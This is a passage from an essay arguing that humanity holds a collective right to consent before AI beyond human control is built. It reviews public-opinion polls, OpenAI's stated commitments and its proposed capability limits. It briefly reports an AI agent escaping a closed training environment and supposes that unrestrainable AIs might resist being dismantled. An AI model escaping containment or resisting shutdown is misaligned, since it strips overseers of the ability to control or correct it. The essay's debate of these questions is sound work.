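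*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey on who should decide whether and how to develop such AI. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. About half favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. Many Americans therefore want experts to decide, which is different from wanting humanity to decide.

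YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Five per cent said a great deal, 18 per cent a fair amount, 28 per cent not much and 36 per cent not at all. This suggests little support for handing moral decisions to AI now, but respondents may have been thinking of the chatbots they knew. By contrast, about half of respondents in the European poll that Tasioulas cites were willing to replace some members of parliament with AI.

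Surveys outside rich countries are rarer. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in fifteen countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. People can be concerned about a technology and still want it, so this result mainly shows that people far from Silicon Valley care about the subject.

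None of these polls is an exercise of humanity's right, and even a poll that found 90 per cent support for succession would not waive it. Similarly, a 2016 opinion poll showing that most Britons wanted to leave the European Union did not take Britain out of it. Poll respondents choose among answers written by others, usually without discussing them, and nobody has agreed to abide by the result. The International Court of Justice looks for a people's freely expressed will, and a sample of two thousand is not enough to establish that.

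Being resigned to superhuman AI is not the same as consenting to it either. In the 2025 survey, 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it, including many who must have opposed developing it under current conditions. The polls do show that developers cannot claim to be carrying out an obvious public wish.

### Building without a mandate

Some developers agree that the decision is not theirs alone. In 2016, Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI never created this board, and condemns building superintelligence without people's permission as tyranny. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's published principles still include making decisions about AI through democratic processes, not just within AI labs. SiliconANGLE's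 *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reports that in August 2026 Altman warned against a future in which most people had no voice.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that people must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". This wording lists humanity's control separately from individual freedom, as a defender of the collective right would. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and that every leading lab should make the same commitment.

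Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman for AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

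That may be too harsh. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. But the company imposed this pause on itself and could end it at any time. In Pettit's terms, even a sincere developer has power over the people who depend on its restraint.

Whether developers infringe humanity's right depends on what they build. A company that makes a better diagnostic system does not need a mandate from humanity, because people can still regulate or ban the system. But a company that knowingly builds AIs that no human institution could restrain is deciding for everyone, and it infringes humanity's right if that right exists. Permission from the company's government would not be enough, because that government cannot waive the rights of other peoples.

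The hard case is a developer who expects to keep control of its AIs but might be wrong. If the AIs stay under control, humanity's future remains open, but the developer has still gambled with something that belongs to everyone. Whether or not control is lost, other people can reasonably demand to be asked first, or at least to be shown the safeguards.

Developers often reply that if they stopped, less careful rivals would overtake them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments or other outside institutions to restrain everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Competition may make a developer less blameworthy, but it does not mean that humanity has consented. It also gives developers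 a strong reason to support rules that bind them all.

A more sweeping objection is that no technology has ever had humanity's consent. Nobody asked the world's permission to introduce the printing press, electricity or the internet. These inventions transformed the lives of people who had never agreed to them, and most people are glad that no world assembly could stop them. If AI needs humanity's consent, it seems that these inventions did too.

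The reply is that earlier inventions left people able to decide what to do about them. Rulers could license printers, and readers could ignore what they printed. Countries used leaded petrol for decades before banning it, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People could usually change course even when a technology was harmful, although they could not undo all the harm.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because they could kill billions of people and nobody asked humanity before building them. But this precedent does little to support AI developers. Many people think a few governments had no right to expose everyone else to that danger, and their doing so does not show that it was permissible. Humans also still control nuclear weapons and have dismantled most of the warheads they once had, whereas AIs that no one could restrain might not allow themselves to be dismantled.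 The demand for consent can therefore be limited to systems that could take away people's power to reverse their decisions, which would exclude most AI and most other technology.
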